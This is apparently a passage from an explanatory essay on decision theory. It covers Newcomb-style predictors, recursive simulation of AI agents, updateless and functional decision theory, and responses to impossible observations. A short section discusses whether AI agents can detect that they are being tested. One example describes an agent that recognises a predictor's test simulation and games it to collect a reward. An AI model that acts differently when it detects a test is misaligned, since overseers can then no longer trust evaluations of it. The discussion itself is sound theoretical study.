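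A predictor cannot reliably fill the box with probability 4p(1 − p) by simulating the agent's choices, however many it simulates. This rule requires it always to fill the box for an agent that tosses a fair coin and never to fill it for an agent whose choice is certain. But the coin-tosser's simulated choices will sometimes all come out the same, and the predictor then cannot distinguish them from the choices of an agent that never randomises. To follow the rule, it would have to read the agent's probability directly.

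If F is continuous, with no sudden jumps, simulations can still approximate it as closely as anyone likes. If F is also differentiable, so that it has a definite slope everywhere, the paper offers a rule for assigning credences that doesn't mention simulations. The more strongly a process responds to small changes in the agent's policy, the more credence the agent gives to being that process. The paper proves that with these credences, causal decision theory always allows the policy that was best in advance.

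Causal reasoning allows the best policy, but it can also allow bad ones. A policy passes their test when no small shift towards any one action would improve the agent's average result. In one example, a prisoner's dilemma between the twins Dorothea and Theodora, Theodora's behaviour depends on Dorothea's. Dorothea does best by cooperating with a probability of about 0.88. Causal reasoning permits that, but it also permits never cooperating, or cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy available to her.

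The theorem requires F to be smooth, and Cooper and colleagues show that for some predictors with a jump in F, no reasonable credences would help. By "reasonable" they mean, roughly, that the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that has a chance of existing, and none to being in a position that has no chance of arising. Their example is a version of Newcomb's problem with two predictors. Each predictor reads the agent's program and forecasts one box only if the program is certain to take one. The million goes into the box unless both predictors forecast two boxes. The best plan is to be certain to take one box, which earns $1,000,000, while any other plan earns at most $1,000. Suppose an agent expects to follow the best plan but doesn't know whether it is the real agent or one of the forecasts. If it is one of the forecasts, changing its answer makes no difference,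 since the other forecast is enough to fill the box. If it is the real agent, taking both boxes gains it an extra $1,000. It must give some credence to being the real agent, so taking both boxes looks better whatever the rest of its credences are.

The credences are also odd when nobody is running a simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might still think it could be "an entity in Newcomb's Demon's mind", because perhaps whether it could be a given thing should depend only on that thing's behaviour or function. But in another version of the twins example, one permitted set of credences makes Dorothea two-thirds sure that she is at one of Theodora's decisions, and another makes her five-sixths sure. She should cooperate on either set. A belief about where one is shouldn't have two equally correct values, and these numbers look more like weights that make the causal calculation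 give the right answer. Cooper and colleagues say explicitly that they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies. They find such beliefs, but this doesn't show that Dorothea has any reason to suspect that she is her sister.

### Agents that watch simulations of themselves

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, describe a setup that explicitly simulates the agents and deliberately leaves them unsure whether they are in a simulation. Two AI agents are about to play a prisoner's dilemma. For example, each might get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other agent gets 0. Each agent then does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

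Before two agents play a game, a device simulates it and shows both of them the result. If the simulated agents have no such device, any agent that sees a result knows that it is real and that its choice can no longer influence the other agent, so it defects.

The remedy is to give the simulated agents the device as well, along with the agents in their simulations, and so on. To keep this from going on forever, the device has a small chance of refusing each time. In outline, the program looks like this:

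```
play(strategy1, strategy2, refuse):
    with probability refuse:
        seen = []
    otherwise:
        seen = play(strategy1, strategy2, refuse)
    moves = (strategy1(seen), strategy2(seen))
    return seen + [moves]
```

The third-to-last step matters most because that is where the program calls itself, before anyone moves. Suppose the device returns yes twice and then no, so the program calls itself twice. The innermost pair of agents see an empty list and must move immediately. The next pair see one round of moves, and the real pair see two. Only the real pair's round, which is the last in the finished list, affects the payoffs.

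Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is equivalent to playing the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Let c be the chance that the device agrees to simulate. The real pair see exactly k earlier rounds with probability c^k(1 − c), so the strategies' responses to k rounds have that weight in the expected payoff. In a repeated game where each round matters c times as much as the one before, the round after k earlier ones has the same weight, once the weights are scaled to add up to 1. Any pair of strategies therefore has the same expected payoffs in both games. The innermost simulation, which begins last, corresponds to the first round.

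The equivalence also holds from an agent's own point of view. An agent that has just seen m rounds may be real or inside a simulation that another pair is about to watch. The probability that it is n levels below reality is c^n(1 − c), whatever m is. If the device refuses 1% of the time, every agent should think it has a 1% chance of being real. Thirders and the main rival school of halfers agree on this number, because at most one pair in any game sees exactly m rounds, so no two pairs in the same game have the same evidence.

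This makes cooperation possible. Suppose that both agents use a *grim trigger*, a strategy that cooperates until a defection appears in the list and defects from then on. An agent sees a list with no defections in it. If it cooperates, the real agents will end up with 3 each. If it defects, it gets 5 in the event that it is real, which has probability 1 − c. Otherwise the next pair will see the defection and defect, as will every pair above them, and the real payoff will be 2. Defecting doesn't pay as long as

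5(1 − c) + 2c ≤ 3

which means that c must be at least 2/3. At c = 0.99, defecting is worth 2.03 on average and cooperating is worth 3.

The device doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Always defecting is still an equilibrium, since neither agent could gain by changing its strategy alone. An agent can also use a grim trigger for extortion, for example by insisting that the other agent accept being defected against whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of ten.

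The scheme is also fragile, because cooperation collapses for all the agents if even one possible observation shows an agent that it is real. Suppose both agents know that the device never runs more than 100 levels of simulation. A pair that sees 100 rounds then knows that it is real, and it defects. A pair that sees 99 knows that anyone watching it will defect regardless, so it defects too, and the same reasoning applies to each pair down to the innermost. Kovarik and colleagues show that a fixed limit makes the game equivalent to one with a known last round, where repetition does not help sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

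### Could the agents really not tell?

All of this assumes that a simulated agent can't tell that it is simulated. The earlier objection from consciousness would make such an undetectable simulation impossible in principle. Kovarik and colleagues reply that, whatever the merits of this objection for humans, it is hard to see how it applies to an AI agent. Even the "real" agent is a program that learns about its surroundings through a stream of bits, and a simulator could in principle supply the same stream. Even if some advanced, conscious AI could always tell, people have long tested simple programs in simulations that the programs can't detect. A programmer could write one of these programs to reason explicitly about whether it is being tested.

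The other objection is that indistinguishable simulations are impossible in practice, because a capable agent could always find some experiment that reveals the simulation. The reply is that this depends on the task. Suppose that Alice and Bob each want to give more to a charity if the other does. They send programs to a trusted third party, Cecile, who can donate up to $100,000 for each of them. Each program receives a list of numbers, representing the donations in the nested simulations, and outputs a number. Cecile runs the recursive procedure and donates the amounts that the outermost programs output. As long as her computer is secure, the list is the only information either program has, so it can't tell whether its output will determine a real donation.

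If the programs instead had to log in to Alice's and Bob's bank accounts and send the money themselves, Cecile would have to build convincing replicas of two online banks. Kovarik and colleagues expect a convincing simulation to become much harder to build as an agent has more contact with the outside world. This seems right, so the donation example shows only that some agents can't tell whether they are in a simulation. How often today's AI models notice that they are in a test has to be measured.

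### Must a prediction contain an observer?

Cecile runs the programs, but a predictor that faces a person may not simulate that person. Neal argues that the right choice in Newcomb's problem depends on whether the predictor does. He describes a predictor that someone with enough money and few scruples could build now. It sorts people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and checks what people in each category have usually chosen. It needs to be right only slightly more than 50.05% of the time for evidential and causal decision theory to recommend different choices. This predictor doesn't simulate anyone thinking about the boxes, so a participant has no reason to suspect that they are inside it. The same applies to Parfit's driver and to any observation that nobody simulates.

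Neal thinks that participants should take both boxes in such cases. He argues partly from a simpler problem in which the predictor makes a single prediction for everybody, based on what most people choose. If most people take one box, everyone's opaque box is full, and two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 while one-boxers leave with $1,000,000. If most people take both, two-boxers get $1,000 and one-boxers get nothing. Two-boxers always end up richer than one-boxers, even though each two-boxer expects to be poor because they take their own choice as a sign of what the majority does. Neal sees the version with individual predictions as the same problem with more complicated causes. A one-boxer can fairly reply that the original is puzzling because one-boxers usually leave with more money, and that the simpler problem lacks this feature.

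Neal thinks near-perfect prediction is different because some people's choices will depend on whether a particular memory happens to surface or their pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. He argues that to be right 99.99% of the time, a predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts in detail, as well as the room. He assumes *functionalism*, the view that what makes something a mind is how it works and not what it is made of. On that view, the simulation is conscious, the participant can't tell which of the two they are, and evidential and causal decision theory both recommend taking one box. If the simulation were unconscious, Neal thinks participants would know they weren't it, and he would instead give the advice he gives for prediction by category.

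Neal also doubts that anyone could build such a predictor for human beings. Quantum physics doesn't allow a perfect copy of an unknown physical state without disturbing the original. He thinks it is probably possible in principle to create a conscious being very like the participant, but that for some people this being would often choose differently than they would. By contrast, anyone with access to a program on an ordinary computer can copy it exactly.

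Aaronson says a predictor has to copy the whole person, since predicting this one choice is "you-complete", or as hard as predicting anything else about you. He imagines a chooser who is annoyed with the predictor and decides by counting the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", three memories from a childhood summer. The total is 27, which is odd, so he takes one box, and a predictor that didn't know about the summer camp would have had to guess.

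A commenter called Wolfgang objected that the predictor only has to forecast which box someone picks, and that simulating a small part of the brain might be enough. Aaronson answered that a choice *could* depend on any memory, so the predictor must be able to handle whatever the choice might be sensitive to. This is a good answer for the man with the candy bars, but a poor one for someone who made up their mind about Newcomb's problem years ago and will never reconsider. Wolfgang later pointed out that if Aaronson's solution became famous, a predictor would only have to find out whether a person had heard of it and accepted it. There would then be no simulation, and the person would no longer have a reason to take one box.

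Neal's claim about accuracy faces the same difficulty, though simple arithmetic gives it some support. Suppose the predictor can easily predict people whose minds are made up but has to guess about the waverers, and gets half of them right. It could then reach 99.99% accuracy overall only if no more than one participant in 5,000 were a waverer, and real crowds surely contain more than that. But this shows only that the predictor must simulate the waverers. A participant who knows they are not a waverer may have little reason to think that the predictor simulated them.

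Chris Leong, who writes about these problems on LessWrong, objects to the step from "the predictor simulates me" to "I might be in the simulation". To predict a choice, he argues, a predictor may need to simulate only the parts of the mind that make decisions, and not the rest of what makes someone who they are. He thinks people who say the agent could be in the simulation are confused. He is describing the case as an outsider who can see which process is the person and which is a calculation about the person, and he doesn't claim that an agent could tell the difference from the inside.

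This is a serious problem for Aaronson's definition, which stipulates that anything that predicts you is you, but it is less of a problem for the doubt itself. If an agent's choice depends on the thought "I may be the simulation, so I should take one box," a simulation that works by retracing the agent's reasoning must include that thought, even if it omits the agent's taste in music. It will contain something that represents itself as standing in front of two boxes and wonders whether it is real. Functionalists and their opponents disagree about whether this is enough for there to be an observer, and Leong's point about the missing parts doesn't settle the question.

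The agent doesn't need to settle whether Leong is right, as long as it cares about the real agent's winnings and the stakes are high. Suppose it is 99% confident that Leong is right and thinks that, if he is wrong, it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. Its credence in being the simulation is then 0.5%, about five times the break-even credence, and taking one box still has an expected advantage of $4,005. If the opaque box could hold only $2,000, the break-even credence would be 1/3, and the same agent should take both boxes. An agent completely convinced by Leong gives no weight to being the simulation, so under causal decision theory it should take both boxes whatever the prize. A predictor that has copied only the decision-making part of its mind will get the same answer and leave the opaque box empty.

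## The view that an observation is an input, whether or not the event occurs

Unlike the doubt about being in a simulation, Vladimir Nesov's argument in the thread under *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* doesn't depend on anyone running one. Nesov treats an agent as an algorithm, a procedure that turns observations into responses. On this view, seeing something happen is just the procedure processing the corresponding observation. It could process "the sky is green" under a blue sky, so an agent can't conclude that something is happening just from seeing it happen. Nesov adds that the agent's response to an observation is definite even if the observation never reaches the agent, no simulation includes it and no predictor asks about it.

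Suppose someone asks what Said Achmiz would do if the sky turned green. The Achmiz in the question sees a green sky just as the real one sees a blue sky, but the real sky still isn't green. Achmiz answered that anyone in that position should behave as if the sky had turned green. Nesov mostly agrees, and thinks that how an agent acts in ordinary situations shouldn't depend much on how real its world is. They disagree about the status of a response that nobody ever makes.

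### A function that nobody calls

Nesov suspected that the word "you" was causing much of the trouble, and switched to the program f, which nobody ever runs on the text "green sky". Here is a program that fits the description:

```
def f(text):
    count = 0
    for letter in text:
        if letter in "aeiou": count = count + 1
    return count % 2
```

The last line returns the remainder when count is divided by 2, so f returns 1 for a text with an odd number of vowels and 0 otherwise. The function is pure because its output depends only on the text, and total because every text is finite, so it always finishes.

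Reading the code is enough to find f("green sky"). The count starts at 0, rises to 1 at the first "e" and to 2 at the second, and doesn't change after that. The remainder is 0, so f("green sky") is 0, and anyone who thinks it is 1 has miscounted. Nesov says that "nothing" can't be the answer either, because f can only output 0 or 1. Achmiz replied that a function nobody calls returns nothing.

An obvious complaint is that the last paragraph ran f on "green sky" by hand. Nesov concedes something close to this, that a proof that the answer is 0 is arguably also evidence that the evaluation took place. A cleaner example would establish something about f("green sky") without working out its value. Take a second program:

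```
def g(text):
    return f(text.replace("blue", "green"))
```

Given "blue sky", g replaces "blue" with "green" and returns whatever f returns for the new string, so g("blue sky") = f("green sky"). This proof uses one line of g and none of f, so it would work even if f were a million lines long and nobody knew what it returned for "green sky". It does require f to be pure, because a function that also read the clock could return different values for the same input at different times.

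Another process can use an equality like this one without knowing either value. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and a twin who reasons exactly as she does. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Before she decides, the agent knows that her twin's output will equal her own, so she compares only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and she cooperates.

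Evidence about what f returns for one text can also come from running it on another. Deleting two copies of the same letter from a text removes either two vowels or none, so it never changes what f returns, and f("green sky") must equal f("grn sky"). Somebody who ran f on "grn sky" last year and still has the result therefore knows what f returns for "green sky", even though nobody has ever given f that text. Parfit's driver, who reads faces, is more like this person than like someone running a simulation.

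There is a general theorem behind the example. A commenter under *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*, a LessWrong post about agents that reason by proving things, states it for Robinson's arithmetic, a very weak theory of the whole numbers. For any function F that a program can compute, there is a formula w such that

- if F(n) = m, the theory proves w(n, m)
- if F(n) ≠ m, the theory proves that w(n, m) is false.

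Texts can be coded as numbers, so the theorem covers f. There are proofs that f("green sky") is 0 and that it is not 1, whether or not anyone writes them down. This shows that the answer isn't arbitrary, though it won't persuade someone who finds an unwritten proof as suspicious as an uncalled function.

### Are the steps inside f settled too?

Nesov makes the stronger claim that the steps f would take to reach its answer are also well defined. In the vowel counter, for example, count is 1 after the third letter of "green sky" and 2 after the fourth, even though the counter is never run on that phrase.

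But the steps depend on more than the function. A second programmer could write a version that reads each text from right to left. It would return the same output as f for every text, but after three letters of "green sky" its count would be 0, because it would have read only "y", "k" and "s". Nesov allows for this by saying that the steps are fixed once someone has specified both f and the abstract machine that would run it. A predictor could therefore predict an agent's response exactly using a program whose steps are nothing like the agent's.

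Nesov calls these steps the procedure's "experience" of observing its input and forming a response. Nobody would say that a vowel counter experiences anything. A program as detailed as a person is a harder case, since its steps would include representing the sky as green and perhaps thinking "I can see it with my own eyes". But it is doubtful that these steps amount to an experience if no machine ever carries them out. Even a functionalist can deny that they do, since a program that never runs performs no function.

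One could argue that somebody really does go through the steps of seeing a green sky by assuming the "Level IV multiverse" proposed by the physicist Max Tegmark, in which every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* recommends this multiverse as the default setting for a general decision theory, since nobody can rule it out. But it also contains green skies, and some of the people who see one are standing under it, so the example no longer shows someone seeing a thing that isn't there.

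Nesov's main point doesn't depend on any of this, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they are agnostic about what kind of thing a computation is. The function f has only one input, the text, so it returns the same output for "green sky" whether the sky is green, a predictor is running a test, or the text never arrives. Adding a second input for whether the event is really happening wouldn't help, because whoever supplies a false text could also supply a false value for that input.

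This is a good reason not to build an agent whose response is supposed to depend on whether its observation is actual, but a much weaker reason for an actual observer to doubt its observation. If a run that never happens involves no experience, it is like the driver's imagined traveller, and nobody is mistaken. Only a real process that feeds the observer a false input could deceive it.

### A program with a false past

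Philh's tit-for-tat program receives a false input of this kind, a forged record of 100 rounds. Most of the program's responses are to histories that can't have happened. A round can go four ways, so there are 4^100 possible records. Tit for tat's own moves are determined by its opponent's, so only 2^100 of these records, or about one in 10^30, could be genuine. The program has a definite response to every record because its rule uses only the last round.

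A slightly better program could detect the forgery by comparing the record with its own code, since tit for tat cooperates in the first round and the record shows it defecting. Achmiz imagined a version that would find its 100 recorded defections suspicious and conclude that someone had tampered with its memory.

The tit-for-tat program compares the record with past moves that its code already determines. An agent looking at a full box B can't run the same check, because it would have to compare the full box with a choice it is still making.

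Nesov gives a case where an agent can profit from knowing that an observation is false. Suppose the agent knows that the sky can't turn green, but a predictor doesn't, and the predictor pays $10 to anyone it expects to sing under a green sky. The agent can adopt the policy of singing under green skies and collect the money without ever singing. If the predictor runs a simulation to check, the simulated agent can recognise the green sky as a test and sing so that the real agent gets paid. This works only if the predictor doesn't realise that the agent has recognised the test.

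### How updateless decision theory treats an observation

After seeing a red ball come out of an urn, an agent that updates in the usual way gives zero probability to every world in which the ball was white and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Dai's program S doesn't do this. Given an input X, it works out what would follow from each output it could return. Any program that runs S on X will receive that output. A program that never runs S on X, and whose behaviour has no logical connection with what S returns for X, will do the same thing whatever S returns, so S can ignore that program without giving it zero probability.

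An agent that treats observations this way can still make use of evidence, as Dai shows with an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. The balls are drawn one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and it gets a score that is best on average when the stated probabilities match the true frequencies. The balls can come out in 10!, or 3,628,800, orders, and the agent never rules any of them out. But the output of S on the history "red" affects the score only in the orders that begin with a red ball, and in four-ninths of those the second ball is also red. The best output is therefore 4/9, the same probability that ordinary updating would give.

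The two methods come apart when something elsewhere depends on the same output. Dai's example is Nesov's *counterfactual mugging*. A predictor called Omega tosses a coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. The agent starts with $100. With a perfect predictor, the averages are

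- paying on heads: ½ × $0 + ½ × $10,100 = $5,050
- refusing on heads: ½ × $100 + ½ × $100 = $100.

If the coin lands tails, the agent never receives the input "heads", but its winnings depend on what S would return for that input. The updateless agent therefore pays when it sees heads. Omega's predictions don't need to be perfect, since paying is better on average whenever it raises the chance of the $10,000 by more than one percentage point. An agent that took seeing heads as proof that the coin had landed heads, and chose on that basis, would keep its $100.

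The only relevant difference between the urn and the mugging is that, with the urn, S's output on "red" affects only the draws in which the agent sees a red ball first. In the urn case, treating the observation as a fact therefore gives the same result as treating it as an input, which is presumably why Achmiz's policy works so well in daily life.

Dai's first version still chose an output only after receiving an input. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) compares it with Dai's later version, which first chooses the whole mapping from inputs to outputs and then looks up the output for the input it received. The difference matters when several runs have to coordinate. Suppose one copy of a program receives the input "1" and another receives "2", and they win $10 if one says A and the other says B. Under the earlier version, the copy that receives "1" has to guess what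 it would say on receiving "2", and nothing in the problem favours either guess. The later version compares the four possible mappings, finds two that win, and picks one of them by a fixed rule, so both copies use the same mapping.

Cooper and colleagues go further in separating observations from events. When they extend their method to several observations, a policy assigns probabilities to actions for each one, but they never have to specify which observation the agent receives in which state of the world. They would have to in an ordinary problem, because an agent's plan for seeing a full box affects only what it does when it sees one. In their setting, that plan can also affect what happens in states where the agent sees something else, and a separate function represents all such effects.

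### How functional decision theory treats an observation

Yudkowsky and Soares write causal and functional decision theory as similar formulas. On receiving an observation x, each theory picks the act a with the highest expected value V:

- causal: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
- functional: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The symbol "do" means that the agent imagines setting something to a given value and works out what would change. P is the agent's beliefs, and G is a diagram of what depends on what. In the causal formula, the agent takes "Obs = x" as given. In the functional formula, x appears only in the name of what the agent sets, its decision procedure's output for the input x, so a new observation changes which output the agent is choosing.

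Their agent Fiona, who follows the functional formula, faces the transparent boxes with a 99% accurate predictor and sees that B is full. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes on seeing B empty. If her procedure's output for a full box is "take B", her expected winnings are

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

and if the output is "take both", they are

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q.

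For any q, taking B alone gives a much higher total than taking both. When q is 1, the totals are $990,010 for B alone and $11,000 for both, which are the averages for the matching and always-both policies.

The second line is strange because Fiona sees a full box but gives most of the weight to an empty one. She reasons that her present thoughts are what her procedure does with the input "full". If that procedure ended in "take both", the predictor would probably have left B empty, and her body would be carrying out her response to an empty box instead. In causal decision theory, the box is full whichever choice she considers.

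In the exchange published by MIRI, functional decision theory means choosing the output with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm". This summary fits a predictor that runs simulations, but someone who proves that f("green sky") equals g("blue sky") hasn't run either function. In their paper, Yudkowsky and Soares use a broader idea, comparing the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Whoever sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure what the other shows, although neither affects the other. The predictor may use a mental model or notes on scratch paper, as long as its forecast depends on the same function as the agent's choice.

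This has limits. If a predictor has only noticed that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, its forecast doesn't depend on the agent's function. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* accepts that the theory then recommends taking both boxes.

### Is it settled in advance which observations occur?

Nesov says there is "no constant fact" about which situations are impossible, because the agent's policy affects which ones are. This is an overstatement for an agent that runs a fixed program. The program determines the policy, which determines whether a perfect predictor fills the box, so there was already a fact about which situations are impossible.

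*Controlling Constant Programs*, a LessWrong post, asks how an agent could control something that is already determined. Suppose one program computes everything that happens in a world, including the agent's choice. If the agent's own code replaces each reference to the agent, the program has no inputs left to vary, so its output is constant. One answer is that the agent's reasoning is part of the calculation that produces this output, and its choice therefore helps determine the result.

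The agent also can't start from the fact and work backwards. *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control* considers an agent that searches for proofs of statements like "if I take action 1, I get $1,000" and takes the action with the best provable result. Suppose it could first prove that it will take action 2. Then it could also prove "if I take action 1, I get $100,000", because in standard logic an "if" statement with a false first part is true whatever the second part is. If that were the best provable result, the agent would take action 1, and it would have proved something false. A consistent agent of this kind that still has time to think therefore can't prove what it is about to do.

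So an agent that sees a full box B may not be able to assume the box really is full if its contents depend on a choice the agent hasn't worked out yet. This claim is narrower than Nesov's, but it is enough for both decision theories.

### Which world does the agent care about?

An agent's choice also depends on what it wants, and Nesov thinks that a question about a green sky can change what it wants. Someone who lives under a blue sky cares about what happens in that world. The person in the question, who sees a green sky, may care about the green-sky world instead, and for that person the blue-sky world is the one that isn't actual. Nesov regards this change as a side effect of how the question puts the person into the other world, and says it doesn't arise if both people have the same preferences.

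Achmiz found this bizarre. People care about whatever world they are in, and nobody would stop caring about everything around them because the sky had changed colour.

Parfit's hitchhiker illustrates Nesov's idea. The driver imagines the traveller standing at the cash machine. If the imagined traveller cares only about the money in his own imagined wallet, he refuses to pay, and the real traveller dies in the desert. If he cares about the real traveller, he pays. Both see the same cash machine, but only the second cares about a world other than the one he sees.

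Dai builds preferences of the second kind into S from the start. S's designer gives it a list of programs, each a way the world might be, and a measure of how good it would be for them to run in different ways. An input doesn't change the list. If no program on it contains a green sky, and nothing in any of them depends on how S responds to one, S has no reason to prefer one response over another.

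That would justify Achmiz's worry if the sky then did turn green, since the agent might do anything. But the fault would lie in the list. Dai says that an agent unsure which program describes its universe needs preferences over all the candidates, which in simple cases means giving each a probability. If a world with a green sky has even a tiny probability, and the response makes no difference in the other worlds, S will choose the response that is best in the green-sky world. It will then behave as Achmiz would, although it never concludes that the sky is green.

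## How to define a response to a situation that cannot arise

Nobody has seen the sky turn green, but nothing in Said Achmiz's own behaviour prevents it. In Parfit's hitchhiker, by contrast, if the driver predicts perfectly, a traveller's own refusal to pay keeps him from ever reaching the city. In the version on the LessWrong wiki, the driver asks whether the traveller can honestly say that he will hand over $1,000 after they reach town. A traveller who never pays will never reach town, so it is unclear what an honest answer would be about.

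Chris Leong's post *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* explains how bad the trouble is. Suppose that the driver takes only people who will pay, that the driver is never wrong, that this traveller never pays, and that he is in town. It follows that he pays and that he doesn't. By the *principle of explosion*, anything at all follows from a contradiction, and the proof is short. He pays, so either he pays or the moon is made of cheese. But he doesn't pay, so the moon is made of cheese. The same steps prove that he tips the driver a million dollars. "What would he do in town?" therefore has every answer, which is no help to a driver who needs one. (Philosophers call an "if it were so" statement whose "if" part could not be true a *counterpossible*, and on the classic theories all of them are true.)

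### A driver who can be wrong

A small error rate removes the contradiction. Leong imagines a random number between 1 and 10,000. If it is 1, the driver picks up whoever is standing by the road. Otherwise, the driver predicts perfectly. If the number is 120, the driver leaves the never-payer in the desert. It still makes sense to ask what the never-payer would have done if the number had been 1, because he would then have reached town and kept his money. Game theorists use small errors in a similar way.

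The change barely affects the payoffs, but it may affect how an agent responds. Leong counts paying as a loss of 50 and being left in the desert as a loss of 1,000,000, so with the fallible driver a traveller who never pays loses 999,900 on average and one who pays loses 50. Paying is still far better. But suppose a traveller would refuse to pay after a lift from a fallible driver, because he would think he was the lucky one in 10,000. After a lift from a perfect driver, he would take his arrival as proof that he was about to pay, and he would pay. If the perfect driver decides by considering what he would do with a fallible one, the driver will conclude that he would refuse and will abandon someone who would have paid.

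Leong also considers a driver who predicts whether the traveller could be in town without contradiction. But it is hard to say what about a traveller would make his being in town contradictory. "I commit to not paying in an impossible situation" doesn't seem to commit anyone to anything. And since all contradictions are logically equivalent, an agent that responded to situations themselves would have to respond the same way to every impossible situation, whether it contained a cash machine or a full box.

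### Leong's construction

Leong's solution is to have the agent respond to a label. He begins with *worlds with holes*, lists of facts that leave out how the traveller decides. The hitchhiker problem has three:

| Label | Time and place | Driver's forecast | Traveller's act | Value to the traveller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at the start, in the desert | open | none yet | 0 |
| 2 | later, in town | pays | open | −50 if he pays, 0 if not |
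| 3 | later, in the desert | refuses | none | −1,000,000 |

Each world has a matching sequence of observations. In o₁, the traveller learns the rules of the problem and sees the desert. In o₂, he then sees the town, and in o₃ he sees the desert again. Counting the rules as observations is unusual, and Leong suggests imagining that an oracle lets the traveller learn them directly.

A function f turns each sequence into a label, so f(o₁) = 1, f(o₂) = 2 and f(o₃) = 3. Another function, m, turns a label back into a world with a hole in it. The construction depends on these labels because there is no coherent world in which a never-payer has observed o₂. His decision rule can still take the number 2 as input and return an act without processing a contradiction.

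Take two travellers, one who always pays and one who never does:

- always pay: d₂(f(o₂)) = d₂(2) = pay
- never pay: d₃(f(o₂)) = d₃(2) = refuse

If d₂ fills the hole in world 2, the result is consistent: the driver forecasts payment, the traveller pays, and he ends up with −50. If d₃ fills it, the driver has forecast payment but the traveller refuses, which is impossible with a perfect driver. To cover this case, Leong's definition has us find a decision rule that is consistent with the observations (here d₂), take the label those observations produce, and give it to the rule that isn't consistent with them. The never-payer's response in town is then d₃(2), which is "refuse". The driver forecasts this and leaves him in world 3.

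The definition uses the payer only to guarantee that label 2 stands for a world somebody could be in. The never-payer's answer depends only on his own rule. If he did receive o₂, he would know that something his model considers impossible had happened. But models can be wrong, so his policy of refusing is a commitment about something that could happen to him.

Suppose a whimsical traveller pays only when it is raining in town. If rain and sunshine both produce label 2, the label doesn't determine whether he pays, so the driver's forecast has no definite value. Leong's remedy is to include such details in the worlds, even when they seem irrelevant to the decision.

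He concludes that we can meaningfully ask what an agent would do on receiving an impossible input, but not what it would do in an impossible situation. He hopes to extend the method to questions like "What if the 1,000th digit of pi were even?", though he admits that it gives little guidance on answering them. He noticed afterwards that updateless decision theory already does something very similar. His post highlights that, in that theory, the agent's table of responses has entries for observations it could not make without contradiction, a feature the theory's supporters rarely discuss.

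Inputs work well here because every real agent does something when it receives one, even if it only crashes. Another approach is to use a logic in which contradictions don't imply everything. But many agents can't reason in such a logic, and we would have to justify choosing one such logic over another.

### Can an agent assume that its situation is possible?

Leong remarks in passing that if you are in a situation, it must be possible. Vladimir Nesov objected to this much as he had objected to Achmiz. An agent that always concludes "this must be possible" will be wrong in every impossible case, and the error matters if a predictor in the real world asks what the agent would do in one of them.

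An imagined traveller probably can't be wrong about anything, but a real agent can certainly suffer for following this rule. A commenter on another of Leong's posts imagined a perfect predictor that cooks the agent's dinner, choosing from the dishes it forecasts the agent will eat. Suppose the agent hates pudding and finds pudding on the table. It could reason that this is really happening, that the predictor is never wrong, and that it is therefore going to eat the pudding. An agent that reasons this way does eat the pudding, which is why the predictor could serve it. The predictor would never serve pudding to an agent that would refuse it. The first agent's argument is valid and its conclusion is true, but the agent would have had a better dinner if it weren't disposed to act on arguments like that.

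Nesov also objected to the word "meaningless". He argued that if we can work out how an agent responds to an input representing an impossible situation, we have found a way to reason about that situation. Leong granted that the word might be too strong. He had been treating situations as the same whenever they are logically equivalent, but inputs as the same only if they have the same wording. Nesov answered that an agent would respond identically to all contradictory descriptions only if it could recognise them as equivalent and had lost track of which problem each one came from, and that no program can recognise such equivalence in general. By this point they were mostly disagreeing about terminology. Both allow the driver to ask how the never-payer would respond to being in town.

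### Cutting the agent out of the world

Nesov's own method has more holes. Leong leaves out the traveller's decision and then defines the driver's forecast separately. Nesov's agent finds every instance of itself in the world, including the one in the driver's forecast, and removes them all. What remains is a function from responses to outcomes, and the agent can then try each response in turn. For the hitchhiker, the function might be

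```
def world(response):
    if response == "refuse":    # the driver's forecast
        return -1000000
    if response == "refuse":    # the traveller in town
        return 0
    return -50
```

Inserting "pay" gives −50, and inserting "refuse" gives −1,000,000. Neither produces a contradiction, because the program no longer contains an agent whose real behaviour could conflict with the inserted response. No response makes the program reach the line that returns 0, which describes a traveller who reaches town and keeps his money.

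This method handles perfect predictors easily. Their forecasts are equivalent to the agent's response, so each forecast is another place where the agent finds itself. Nesov expects problems with imperfect predictors, such as one with so little computing power that the agent can work out its forecast before choosing.

Finding the instances is the hard part, because they needn't look like the agent. *Controlling Constant Programs* gives a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor runs a program called agent2, which resembles the agent only in having the same output. An agent that looked only for its own code would miss agent2, conclude that it controlled nothing but its own choice, and take both boxes. The same post warns against giving the agent a world program with a slot marked "your action", because the agent may then ignore the forecast. It recommends filling in all such slots,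 keeping no record of where they were, and making the agent rediscover what depends on it.

However, an agent that searches for anything with the same output as its own will also find things that have no connection to its decision. Suppose the traveller is going to pay, and a sign at a car park in town says "PAY". If the matching output makes the sign an instance of his decision procedure, then inserting "refuse" changes the sign too, and he will conclude that he can end parking charges by refusing to pay the driver. Nesov concedes this problem, giving the example of an agent that will in fact answer "No" and so finds itself behind every "No" that anybody utters. The agent could insist on a match with its whole policy, which would exclude the sign, but would also exclude a driver who has worked out only what the traveller would do in town.

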